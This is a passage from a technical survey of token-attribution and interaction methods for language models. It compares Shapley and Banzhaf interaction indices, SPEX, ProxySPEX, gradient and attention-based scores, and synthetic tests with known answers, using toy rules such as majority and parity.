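This is the leave-one-out score minus the effect of adding one token to an empty prompt, divided by 100. The Shapley-Taylor score of a pair depends only on the total and the effect of adding one token to an empty prompt. Both indices average over an enormous number of sets but give information that the two single-token tests already gave.

Larger groups help little. By the same cancellation, the Shapley interaction index is zero under majority for every group of 2 to 52 tokens. Its nonzero values are hard to interpret. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that in a majority of three, the index for the group of all three is −2, although the output never exceeds 1. As the number of tokens grows, the total over all groups grows in size without limit and alternates in sign. They prefer their own index because its scores always add up to the output. For majority,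 it assigns nothing to single tokens and everything to pairs, and they interpret this as correctly showing that the rule is all interaction.

Patel and colleagues object that this result does not show whether the tokens are mainly synergistic or mainly redundant. If the threshold were 42 or 60 tokens instead of 51, the Shapley-Taylor score would still be 1/5,050, while the Banzhaf score would be about −0.006 for 42, where the full prompt has many tokens to spare, and 0.006 for 60. They say the Banzhaf score has the same sign as 2k − (n + 3) for a threshold of k, but a direct count gives 2k − (n + 1), which is zero when k = 51 and n = 101. So the Banzhaf index is better at describing thresholds above or below a majority, and its zero for a majority reflects a real balance between synergy and redundancy. A reader who sees only the zero would still take it to mean that the tokens act independently.

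The Shapley-Taylor score is nonzero but very hard to estimate. In a random order, a given pair contributes +1 about 1.01 percent of the time and −1 about 0.99 percent. Estimating the difference to within 10 percent takes about 51 million orders, compared with 10,000 for a single token's Shapley value.

### Too many groups to list

These indices also become impractical for long prompts, because the number of groups of d tokens in a prompt of n tokens grows roughly as n^d. A prompt of 101 tokens has 79 million groups of five, while a prompt of 1,000 has about 8 trillion. Dhamdhere and colleagues dealt with this by using a gradient method to choose a few influential words, then calculating interactions only among those. This works for "not" and "bad" if at least one of them stands out, but when influence is distributed across many words, it can discard them before calculating any interactions.

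Another approach is to fit a formula, with one term for each group of up to d tokens, to the outputs for all subsets of the prompt. The Faith-Banzhaf index weights the subsets equally, and the Faith-Shap index uses Shapley-style weights that favour nearly empty and nearly full prompts. The number of terms is again a problem, and adding pairs doesn't improve the fit to a majority vote. Swapping the present and removed tokens always reverses the vote's outcome, and pair terms can't contribute to a rule with that property. Both indices therefore give every pair zero. Faith-Banzhaf gives every token 0.08, the same as a linear surrogate fitted to random masks, and Faith-Shap gives every token 1/101, the same as the Shapley value.

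### How SPEX searches

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the groups by borrowing a technique from digital communications. Their method, whose name is short for Spectral Explainer, first rewrites the value function as a sum of parity checks:

v(S) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

T runs over all sets of tokens. The last factor is +1 if an even number of the tokens in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T, and its degree is the number of tokens in T. With 101 tokens there are 2^101 coefficients, as many as there are values of v, so the rewriting alone does not make the description of v shorter. It helps if v is sparse, meaning that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, and if the large coefficients have low degree. The squared coefficients, excluding the constant F(∅), add up to the variance of v over random masks, so each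 squared coefficient is the part of the variance that its set T accounts for.

The search has five steps:

1. Design the masks. SPEX draws a random table with eight rows and a 0 or 1 for each token. Each of the 256 possible selections of rows gives one mask, which keeps a token if an odd number of the selected rows have a 1 for it. SPEX does this with three separate tables.
2. Sort the coefficients into groups. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs from one table gives 256 numbers, and each is the sum of a different group of coefficients. Engineers call this mixing aliasing. If only a few dozen coefficients are large, many of them will be the only large one in their group.
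3. Give each set a signature. SPEX repeats all the masks after switching a fixed selection of tokens from kept to removed or the reverse. This changes the sign of F(T) if the selection contains an odd number of the tokens in T. Repeating this with different selections produces a pattern of signs that identifies T.
4. Decode the signature. The smaller coefficients in a group act as noise and can turn some signs the wrong way. SPEX takes its selections from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code, so that a decoder can recover T from an imperfect pattern.
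5. Subtract and repeat. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the corresponding group in all three tables. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, so the decoding starts again and continues until it finds nothing new. Coding theorists call this message passing.

For 101 tokens, SPEX uses the original masks and 40 switched versions, so it runs the model 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 times. For 1,000 tokens it needs only 43,008 runs, because the number of switched versions grows logarithmically with input length.

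The main restriction is in the fourth step. Basic decoding is guaranteed to work only if the number of tokens in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, and Kang and colleagues set t to 5. It is therefore guaranteed to recover a pair with up to three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is correct. The decoder they used also uses how clear each sign is, which lets it correct more errors, but degree 5 remains an approximate upper limit.

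### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on HotpotQA and on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts from a passage. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the reviews, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered the questions. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of variance in the model's output that the fitted formula explains on 10,000 new random masks. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear methods.

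| Input | Linear | SPEX | Coefficients found by SPEX (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.30 | 0.51 | 56 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

The improvement reaches about 20 percentage points but is much smaller for the longest DROP passages. On inputs short enough for the older indices, listing all the groups sometimes matched or slightly outperformed SPEX, but it took far longer as the inputs grew.

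On HotpotQA, SPEX's highest-ranked groups also overlapped more than those of the other interaction methods with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In one 128-sentence example, its highest-ranked group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are an unstructured set of sentences, whereas SPEX describes how the sentences combine. The overlap is therefore good evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences, but weaker evidence that it finds the right relationship between them.

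SPEX can find an interaction without explaining it, as a test with a modified puzzle shows. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the people and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered wrongly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. This is plausible, and the influence would then be non-literal, because the words would matter as signs of a familiar text. But the score shows only that the four words act together. The researchers did run a further experiment on a small Llama model that also had trouble with the puzzle. Deleting the last sentence, about the strain of pulling the lever without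 stretching first, raised accuracy from 11.8 to 20.8 percent, although that sentence should have made the right answer easier.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most uses of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reached similar faithfulness with about a tenth as many. It runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. In its tests, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. For 101 tokens, the numbers of masks tested would range from about 1,300 to 5,400.

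The saving depends on a hierarchy among interactions. A decision tree chooses one token at a time, so it finds a group of three most easily if some of the single tokens and pairs within the group also matter. Butler and colleagues tested whether language models show this hierarchy. They took the k sets of tokens with the largest coefficients for an input and measured, for each set, what share of the subsets made by dropping one token were also among the k. For the group {a, b, c}, these subsets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The average share was above 80 percent for film reviews and captioned images.

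The check used only 20 samples and relied on SPEX's fitted coefficients. SPEX finds small sets more easily than large ones, so it could miss a large set whose subsets have no effect. But the fits explained more than 90 percent of the variance, so any missing sets can't have mattered much for those inputs. It is unknown whether the hierarchy also holds where SPEX fits poorly, as on DROP.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the language model. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, also uses trees, but can add a correction estimated from their prediction errors. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction becomes noisier as groups get larger, and the paper recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Beyond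 that, the number of runs should be much larger than n^(k−1) for groups of k among n features, which for groups of three among 101 tokens means well over 10,000. Better estimation can't overcome a limit of the Shapley interaction index itself, which is zero for two tokens under majority even when estimated perfectly.

### Dense influence and high-order influence

The Fourier coefficients of the five rules show which assumptions each one breaks. The table leaves out the constant.

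| Rule | Non-zero coefficients | Degrees | Variance explained by single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 101 | 1 | 100% |
| Any | 2^101 − 1 | 1 to 101 | almost none |
| Majority | 2^100 | every odd degree | 64% |
| All | 2^101 − 1 | 1 to 101 | almost none |
| Parity | 1 | 101 | none |

A single coefficient describes parity completely, so parity is as sparse as a function can be, but that coefficient has degree 101, far above SPEX's limit of about 5. Parity also has no lower-order effects, so a decision tree gains nothing from its first split, whichever token it chooses. Butler and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they built an artificial function from ten random groups of five inputs, with no effects for smaller groups. Boosted trees, the best proxy on hierarchical functions, did poorly on it.

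Majority has the opposite problem. Its largest coefficients have degree 1, but there are 101 of them, all equal, and the rest of the variance is spread over a vast number of larger groups. Groups of even size have no effect, for the same reason that the Faith indices give pairs zero. Groups of three therefore have effects while the pairs within them have none, so the hierarchy fails. If ProxySPEX kept the 200 largest coefficients, including the constant, it would score 51 percent on the measure that exceeded 80 percent for real inputs.

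ProxySPEX could still do fairly well on majority, because 200 coefficients are enough to include all 101 single tokens, which explain 64 percent of the variance. SPEX might also find many of these single-token coefficients, since each would be about twice as large as the typical noise in its group. Including every set of up to five tokens would raise the explained variance to about 80 percent, but would require another 79 million coefficients.

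With a longer prompt, 200 coefficients are too few to cover even the single tokens. Under a majority rule over 1,001 tokens, they explain about 13 percent of the variance. In SPEX, each of the 256 groups would contain about four equally large coefficients, so the decoder would rarely find one alone in its group.

Dense influence and high-order influence are therefore separate obstacles. A higher degree limit could let SPEX recover parity, but it wouldn't help with a majority of 1,001 tokens. Keeping more coefficients would help with that majority but not with parity. The functions "any" and "all" are both dense and high-order, and random masks still almost never change their output.

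### Are language models sparse and low-degree?

SPEX's results on film reviews are good evidence against a majority-like rule. In reviews of 64 to 127 words, it explained 87 percent of the variance with an average of 118 coefficients. Under a majority rule, that many coefficients could explain only about 64 percent. For the longest reviews, 82 coefficients explained 71 percent, but they would explain less than 4 percent if 1,500 words each had one vote. These are averages, so they don't rule out dense influence in individual reviews, but they suggest that a limited number of words and phrases usually dominates.

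Other evidence for sparsity is weaker than it sounds because researchers often report sparsity as a fraction of all possible interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced a model's outputs with little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that only a small fraction of interactions have large effects. But by Qin and colleagues' method, their 13-word example question has 16,384 possible interactions, and 3 percent of those is about 490. Under the sum rule, every token matters equally, yet only about 4 in 10^29 of the Fourier coefficients are non-zero. Influence can therefore involve the entire prompt even when only a tiny fraction of interactions are non-zero.

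The choice of tasks also favours sparse results, as it did with ContextCite. Film reviews often state their verdict in a few words, and the answer to every HotpotQA question in the experiments depends on at most three sentences. For both question sets, the prompt included an instruction to keep answers as short as possible, so the explained output had little tone or style.

Even on these tasks, 37 percent of the variance remains unexplained for the longer HotpotQA inputs, and nearly half for some DROP passages. This could be due to many small effects, groups too large for SPEX to decode, or errors in the estimated coefficients, and the faithfulness score would be the same in each case.

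The model hypnosis experiments of Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that influence can be low-degree without being sparse. In the lists of animals, single slots and pairs accounted for nearly all of the variance, but most slots contributed. For prompts like these, a plain additive fit with no sparsity penalty may be more useful than a search for a few strong interactions. Low degree is also the more helpful of the two properties when the prompt is not too long, because 101 separate effects are easy to estimate from a few thousand runs.

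### When formatting changes the interactions

Qin and colleagues come closer to testing non-literal influence. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in templates that differed only in details such as separators and capitalization ("ANSWERS" instead of "Answers"). They measured interactions among the words of the question and its options under each template.

Small formatting changes greatly altered these interactions. When a change of template changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 percent kept their sign and approximate size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, while the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed. Interactions among many words were the least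 stable, and this was also true with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks.

Part of this instability may come from the way they measure interactions. Their basic score for a group of d words adds and subtracts 2^d outputs. If a new template shifts each output slightly and independently, the typical error in the score grows as 2^(d/2), which is 2 times the original shift for a pair and 32 times for a group of ten. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly because these coefficients don't amplify noise this way. Sign reversals among small groups would therefore be more surprising than the finding that large groups are the most sensitive.

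The experiment also shows how an interaction method can miss the cause of a change. Qin and colleagues treat the template as fixed background, so they never score its words or capitals. Someone who analysed only one version of the prompt would see strong interactions among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" but couldn't tell that they depended on the formatting. One remedy would be to treat the choice of template as an extra on/off feature. This would double the number of possible inputs, but the second-order difference between the template and "NOT" would directly measure how much the formatting changes the effect of that word.

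## Can gradients and attention see many small effects?

One backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every token, without sampling, so gradients can measure many small effects and add them up. They can still miss redundant influence, because slightly changing one token has no effect where the output has levelled off. Attention scores can take even less compute, but the most accurate of them counts only a token's strongest route to the answer, and those that add up all routes mostly reflect how early the token appears.

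### Three gradient scores

Let F be the output score as a function of the embeddings, and x_t the embedding of token t. The gradient ∂F/∂x_t has one entry for each number in the embedding. Three common scores use it:

- Saliency is the length of the gradient, ‖∂F/∂x_t‖.
- Gradient times input is x_t · ∂F/∂x_t, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the results.
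- Integrated gradients is (x_t − x′_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_t dα, where x′ is a reference input called the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients because plain gradients fail where the output is flat. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output by 1 from a baseline of x = 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, which is 0.5, and multiplies it by the distance of 2, giving a score of 1. In practice this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input x and at the baseline x′.

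The baseline therefore determines what the scores explain. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each embedding with a vector of zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that ordinary next-token predictors never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Its own model learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding is a more natural baseline. The baseline can also be a second text. With "the" as the baseline for "teh", the scores would explain only the effect of the typo, provided both versions split into the same number of tokens.

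### Gradients under the five rules

The value function v covers only tokens that are fully present or fully absent, so it has no gradient. The multilinear extension fills in the values between:

f(q) = Σ_S v(S) Π_{i∈S} q_i Π_{i∉S} (1 − q_i)

As Dhamdhere and colleagues explain, f(q) is the average output when each token i is present with probability q_i. It changes linearly with each q_i, so its slope with respect to q_i is the average output with token i minus the average output without it. When every q_i is 1, this slope is the leave-one-out score. Saliency and gradient times input would therefore give every token zero under "any" and "majority". Higher derivatives would not help much, because at the full prompt they are all zero up to order 50 under "majority" and up to order 100 under "any", since removing that many tokens changes nothing.

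Integrated gradients would follow the diagonal from q = 0 to q = 1, with all the q_i equal. The slope along this line is the e(q) of the Shapley section, and the area under it is the Shapley value, 1/101 for every token under all five rules. The number of steps matters when the slope is concentrated in a small part of the path. Under "any", nearly all of the effect occurs at the start. Twenty steps, each with the slope measured at its midpoint, give scores that add up to only 0.40, while 300 steps come within 1 percent of the correct total. The error is easy to spot because completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

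### Why a real network can differ

Computing f exactly would take 2^101 runs, so integrated gradients uses the network itself instead. Halfway along a path from zeros, every embedding is half its usual size, which is different from a prompt with a random half of its tokens present. These halfway points don't correspond to any text, and v doesn't constrain how the network behaves there.

Two networks can therefore agree on every value of v and still produce different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x_1, x_2), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so this is the "all" rule with two members, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the first input 1 and the second 0, because the first is smaller along the whole path. They consider preferring either result somewhat subjective. But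 an investigator using integrated gradients to find the inputs that matter would overlook the second, even though removing it lowers the output to 0.

Redundant inputs can have the same problem. If F is the larger of the two inputs, capped at 1, either input is enough to bring F to 1, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 3. With 101 interchangeable complaints and a function like this, integrated gradients could give the whole score to the complaint with the strongest embedding. Real networks usually combine inputs more smoothly, so such an extreme result is unlikely, but nothing guarantees an even split.

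Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far the integrated gradients path strays from real words. For DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word embedding was 0.34. They chose a path that passes nearer to real words, which reduced the distance to 0.23. The new scores did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On longer reviews, removing the 20 percent of words with the highest scores lowered DistilBERT's probability for its prediction by 0.32, compared with 0.18 for ordinary integrated gradients. However, a sequence of points near real words may still not form a sentence that anyone would write.

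*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time towards the baseline and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. This makes the inputs more natural but removes the advantage integrated gradients has for redundant tokens. By completeness, the integral for each word equals the change in output when the baseline replaces that word alone. This leave-one-out score is zero under "any" and "majority".

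### Saturation and redundant attention

Flat regions are common in language models. Explaining a logit or log-odds instead of a probability avoids the flat region created by the final softmax, but not saturation inside the network. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), for example, this saturation made entire gradient-times-input heatmaps zero.

Attention can saturate too. It averages one vector from each token, its value vector, using weights s_j that come from raw attention scores a_j through a softmax. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient of a logit z as

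∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

where g_j is the effect on z of giving token j more weight. If all the tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, the differences g_j − g_k are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Lowering one token's score only shifts weight to others that do the same work, as in the "any" rule. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. *AtP* (2024) also found that gradients miss real effects when attention is saturated, and reduced these misses by computing the change in attention weights exactly.

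Gradients can still detect redundant tokens, because a token also acts through its value vector, and the gradient along that route doesn't vanish. Suppose 101 identical tokens share the attention equally, the later layers respond in proportion, and we treat the normalization layers as constants. Gradient times input then gives each token 1/101 of their joint contribution, even though deleting one would change nothing. Gradients can therefore reveal some redundancy that leave-one-out misses, contrary to what the multilinear extension suggests.

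The condition about normalization is important because normalization layers rescale each vector to a standard size, which can undo a small reduction in an embedding before it has any effect. GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, holds the scaling constant, corrects for double counting in products, and flattens the attention weights during the backward pass. On a set of yes/no questions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM scored 0.69 on a test that removes the top-ranked tokens, while integrated gradients scored 0.20. Removing the flattening step, which addresses redundant attention, lowered GIM's score on this test only to 0.68, while removing the constant scaling lowered it to 0.36.

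### Signs and norms

Signed scores can cancel when summed. If 50 typos each raise the log-odds of an answer by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1, gradient times input adds up to zero over the passage. That is the correct net effect, but the total hides 100 real effects. Cancellation can also happen within a token, because its score sums contributions from hundreds or thousands of embedding entries, some positive and some negative.

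Saliency takes a norm, which is never negative, so effects can't cancel, but their direction is lost. The 100 typos could have the same saliency scores if they all favoured the same answer and together shifted the log-odds by 10. The norm also measures the largest effect that a tiny change in any direction could have, and there may be no actual word in that direction. Reporting both the signed total of the effects and the total of their absolute values is therefore useful when influence is distributed.

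### Adding up small effects

The main advantage of gradients here is that they have no sampling noise. Estimating one token's Shapley value under majority to within 10 percent took about a million runs of the model, whereas a single backward pass scores the whole prompt. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. We can add thousands of gradient scores over a paragraph without accumulating random error.

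The approximation error remains, since each gradient describes only a very small change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which estimates the effects of components inside a network, adds second-order corrections where a first-order estimate looks unreliable. In three models, it flagged 7 to 19 percent of components and reduced the median error by 10 to 30 percent. The uncorrected errors partly cancelled, which is encouraging for totals but doesn't make individual scores accurate.

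In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared methods on localized and distributed influence. They used SQuAD reading questions, where the answer usually depends on one phrase, and IMDb film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. They measured the probability of the correct next token, first with the top-ranked tokens replaced by zeros and then with only the top-ranked tokens kept. The table shows the second result minus the first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher scores are better.

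| Method | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Part of the drop on IMDb comes from the test itself. So many words carry the sentiment that removing or keeping even a well-chosen few may change little, and a perfect ranking might also score lower there. But the methods were tested on the same reviews, and gradient times input did hardly better than a random ranking.

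Layer-wise Target Propagation traces the target token's output direction back through the network in one backward pass. It follows both the information that attention copies and the calculations that decide where attention goes. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that this lets it accumulate evidence from many tokens. However, its summed scores do not closely match the target logit. On a normalized measure of the gap, where zero is a perfect match, it scored 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The method also ignores second-order effects between components, so Jantsch and colleagues expect it to be less reliable when synergy is strong.

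### Adding second-order terms: HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that a gradient can be zero while a larger change still matters. Their score for token i combines three quantities:

score_i = M_i × (0.5 S_i + 0.5 I_i)

M_i measures how much information attention could carry from token i to the output, and its values across all prompt tokens add up to one. S_i measures the curvature of the output's log-probability, using second derivatives with respect to token i's embedding. I_i measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes when the method masks token i.

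HETA did much better than nine other methods in tests by Pramanik and colleagues, who developed it. With the model GPT-J on a task about long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on a measure of how far the output shifts under perturbations guided by the attribution scores. No other method exceeded 2.05. In a second test, Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a science question, and HETA again had the highest scores, from 4.25 to 5.10. These scores are puzzling because the paper describes the measure as the share of attribution on relevant tokens minus the share on the story, which can't exceed 1.

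The second-order term is also less suited to distributed influence than it sounds. The formula for S_i uses only second derivatives within one token's embedding, not those that link two tokens. I_i masks one token at a time, so it is zero under "any" and "majority". Curvature can help when a gradient is zero at a peak or a valley, but not on a plateau, where the curvature is also zero. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function log(1 + e^z) at very negative z. At z = −10, the gradient and the second derivative are both about 0.000045, so the second derivative is no easier to detect.

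HETA takes more time and memory than simpler methods, and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers computed the curvature in only the last six layers. HETA's scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token made the output more or less likely.

### Explaining the whole distribution

Most gradient scores explain one output token, which is awkward for influences such as tone. A formal prompt may make many formal words slightly more likely without strongly favouring any one of them. The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues address this by measuring the effect of each input token on a chosen direction v in the final hidden state y:

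influence_t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖, where J_t = ∂y/∂x_t

The Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises one target token's logit. The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole next-token distribution. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how concentrated the distribution is. Each needs only one backward pass.

KL divergence, the usual measure of change between two distributions, is at its minimum of zero when the input is unchanged, so its gradient is zero for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore base the Fisher Scope on the curvature of KL divergence, which they can calculate from the output probabilities and the matrix W.

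They tested the scopes on six models by replacing the top 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zeros and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The best scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, but often only slightly. On the word-prediction task, where lower is better, the smallest Llama model's result was −1.32 with the Fisher Scope, −1.28 with gradient times input and −0.26 with random tokens. This supports targeting the whole distribution, but the two tasks were predicting a passage's last word and translating German, and neither tested style detection. The scopes also describe one output position at a time, so explaining a formal reply would mean combining scores over many positions.

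### The strongest route through attention

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use attention weights without gradients. They treat the network as a grid with one node for each token at each layer. A token's information can stay at its own position or move to a later one, and each step has a resistance:

resistance = 2 / (attention weight + 1 if the position stays the same)

The attention weight is the average over all heads in the layer. RIFT finds the path from a token to the answer position with the lowest total resistance, and the token's score is 1 divided by that total. A standard shortest-path algorithm scores every token of a prompt in a few milliseconds.

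To test RIFT's scores, Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens at random and measured the change in the answer. They used 576 prompts and four models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, and scored 12 tokens in each prompt. The rank correlation between RIFT and the measured effects was 0.52 to 0.68. Two random replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, so the measurements are noisy. Gradient times input reached 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic prompts. On SQuAD, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for a second.

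Two older methods that add up all routes, attention flow and attention rollout, did much worse. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In a 28-layer model, a token just before the answer position has 28 possible routes to it, while one 100 positions back has about 3 × 10^27. If every route counts, the number of routes can outweigh what the token contributes. Attention rollout also favoured early tokens, and HETA's M_i uses a version of it.

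RIFT's success shows that one strong route often predicts single-token effects when a model looks up a fact, but not that distributed influence follows one strong route. Every prompt asked for a short answer that the model had to find in the text, and the effects were measured by replacing one token at a time. Under "any" or "majority", all these effects would be zero, so detecting the joint influence couldn't improve a method's score.

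The formula also discards weak routes by design. Suppose the answer position gives one token an attention weight of 0.02 in each of 28 layers, and gives another a weight of 0.04 in a single layer and almost none elsewhere. The first token has 28 chances to affect the answer, but RIFT uses only the best one, with a resistance of 100 for the jump. The second token has a resistance of 50, so it ranks higher. If 101 tokens each have a similar weak route, their scores will be low and similar, which correctly suggests that none dominates. But the scores don't add up to an effect, so they can't show whether the tokens matter together. RIFT's scores also don't depend on which answer the model gives, so they can't separate influence on "owl" from influence on any other word at the same position.

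### Position and length

Gradients can detect a non-literal cue if it is part of a token's embedding, as with a misspelled word or the number 087. Length has no embedding, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros keeps the number of positions fixed along its path. If a model's output depends only on that number, the output never changes and every token scores zero. Deleting tokens would reveal an effect because it changes the length. A model trained to respond to length would directly test this difference.

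Position can be easier to separate in older models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token's embedding. Gradient times input can be split into one score for the token and one for its position. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention calculation, as the equations of Jantsch and colleagues show. The input embedding therefore contains no separate position vector to score. A gradient at the token can still change when the token moves, but the score doesn't show how much of the effect comes from its position.

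Attention scores have the opposite weakness, because they can reflect a token's position even when position has little influence. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a token's distance from the answer was nearly unrelated to the effect of replacing it, yet attention flow and rollout depended strongly on position. Liu and colleagues also saw high gradient scores for early tokens in a time series. They attribute these scores to attention sinks, which are early positions that receive high attention regardless of content. Moving the same sentence to different places and measuring the output would test more directly whether position matters.

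## What do tests with known answers show?

When researchers know in advance which inputs matter, attribution methods usually find a single planted word. They are much less reliable when the answer depends on a combination of two words or when several symbols have the same effect. Two models that give identical answers can also receive very different attribution scores. One test on text spread an innocuous cue over whole documents, but it didn't include gradients or Shapley values.

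### Three ways to know the answer

Researchers can set a network's weights by hand, so they know exactly how it reaches its answer. They can also plant a cue in the training data, such as an invented word that always appears with one label, and train an ordinary network on that data. Or they can generate all the data from a known rule, such as images where a shape's position determines the label.

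Hand-built networks give the strongest guarantee that the known answer is right, but they are the least realistic. A trained network may ignore part of what its designers intended it to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data while ignoring the centre. A method that gave the central objects a score of zero would describe this network correctly but fail a test that assumed the network used them.

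This problem is worse for distributed influence. If every sentence of a document carries the same cue, a model can get every label right from the first sentence alone. Its behaviour may then depend on only a few tokens, even though the cue appears throughout the document.

### A network that counts letters

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* contains the closest hand-built test to the majority rule. An LSTM is a network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each one. Yiding Hao, the paper's author, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand. The simplest reads a string of a's and b's and answers "true" if there are more a's than b's. Its memory holds a counter that rises by 0.46 for each a and falls by 0.46 for each b. The score for "true" is the tanh of the counter, which levels off at 1 as the counter rises.

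Every letter matters equally here, so a sound method should give all of them scores of about the same size, positive for a and negative for b. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both did. Occlusion, a form of leave-one-out that replaces a symbol's vector with zeros, got the signs right but gave smaller scores to the rarer letter because of the shape of the curve. In aaabb, removing an a lowers the score from 0.43 to 0, while removing a b raises it only to 0.73.

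Saliency gave every letter a score of zero because each letter enters the network as two numbers with equal and opposite gradients, and Hao added the gradients together. Taking the length of the gradient instead would have given every letter the same positive score, which is correct except for the missing sign.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. It gave zeros to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter returns to zero there. Hao varied how fully the network's internal gates opened. Across settings where the network was 100 percent accurate, the share of test strings with zeroed stretches ranged from 22 to 99.8 percent.

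The choice of which output to explain could also hide every letter's influence. The network's score for "false" is a constant, so every method gave every letter zero when applied to that score, even for strings with more b's. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid this.

The good result for gradient times input probably depends on the strings being short. Hao's examples for this task have five or six letters. With 101 a's, the counter would reach about 47, where the tanh curve is almost flat, so gradient times input would give each letter a score below 10^−39. Integrated gradients would still give each letter about 1/101.

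### Same answers, different scores

Hao's second task uses the letters *a* to *d*. The answer is "true" if the string contains *a* followed by *b*, *b* followed by *c*, *c* followed by *d*, or *d* followed by *c*, with any number of letters in between. One network solves the task with seven counters. Another imitates a finite-state automaton, which stores only its current state and the latest letter. Both networks give the same answer for every string.

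In the string aacb, both a's and the b are relevant, but only one a is needed. For the counter network, occlusion and gradient times input scored both a's zero, as expected under the any rule, while integrated gradients gave both a's positive scores.

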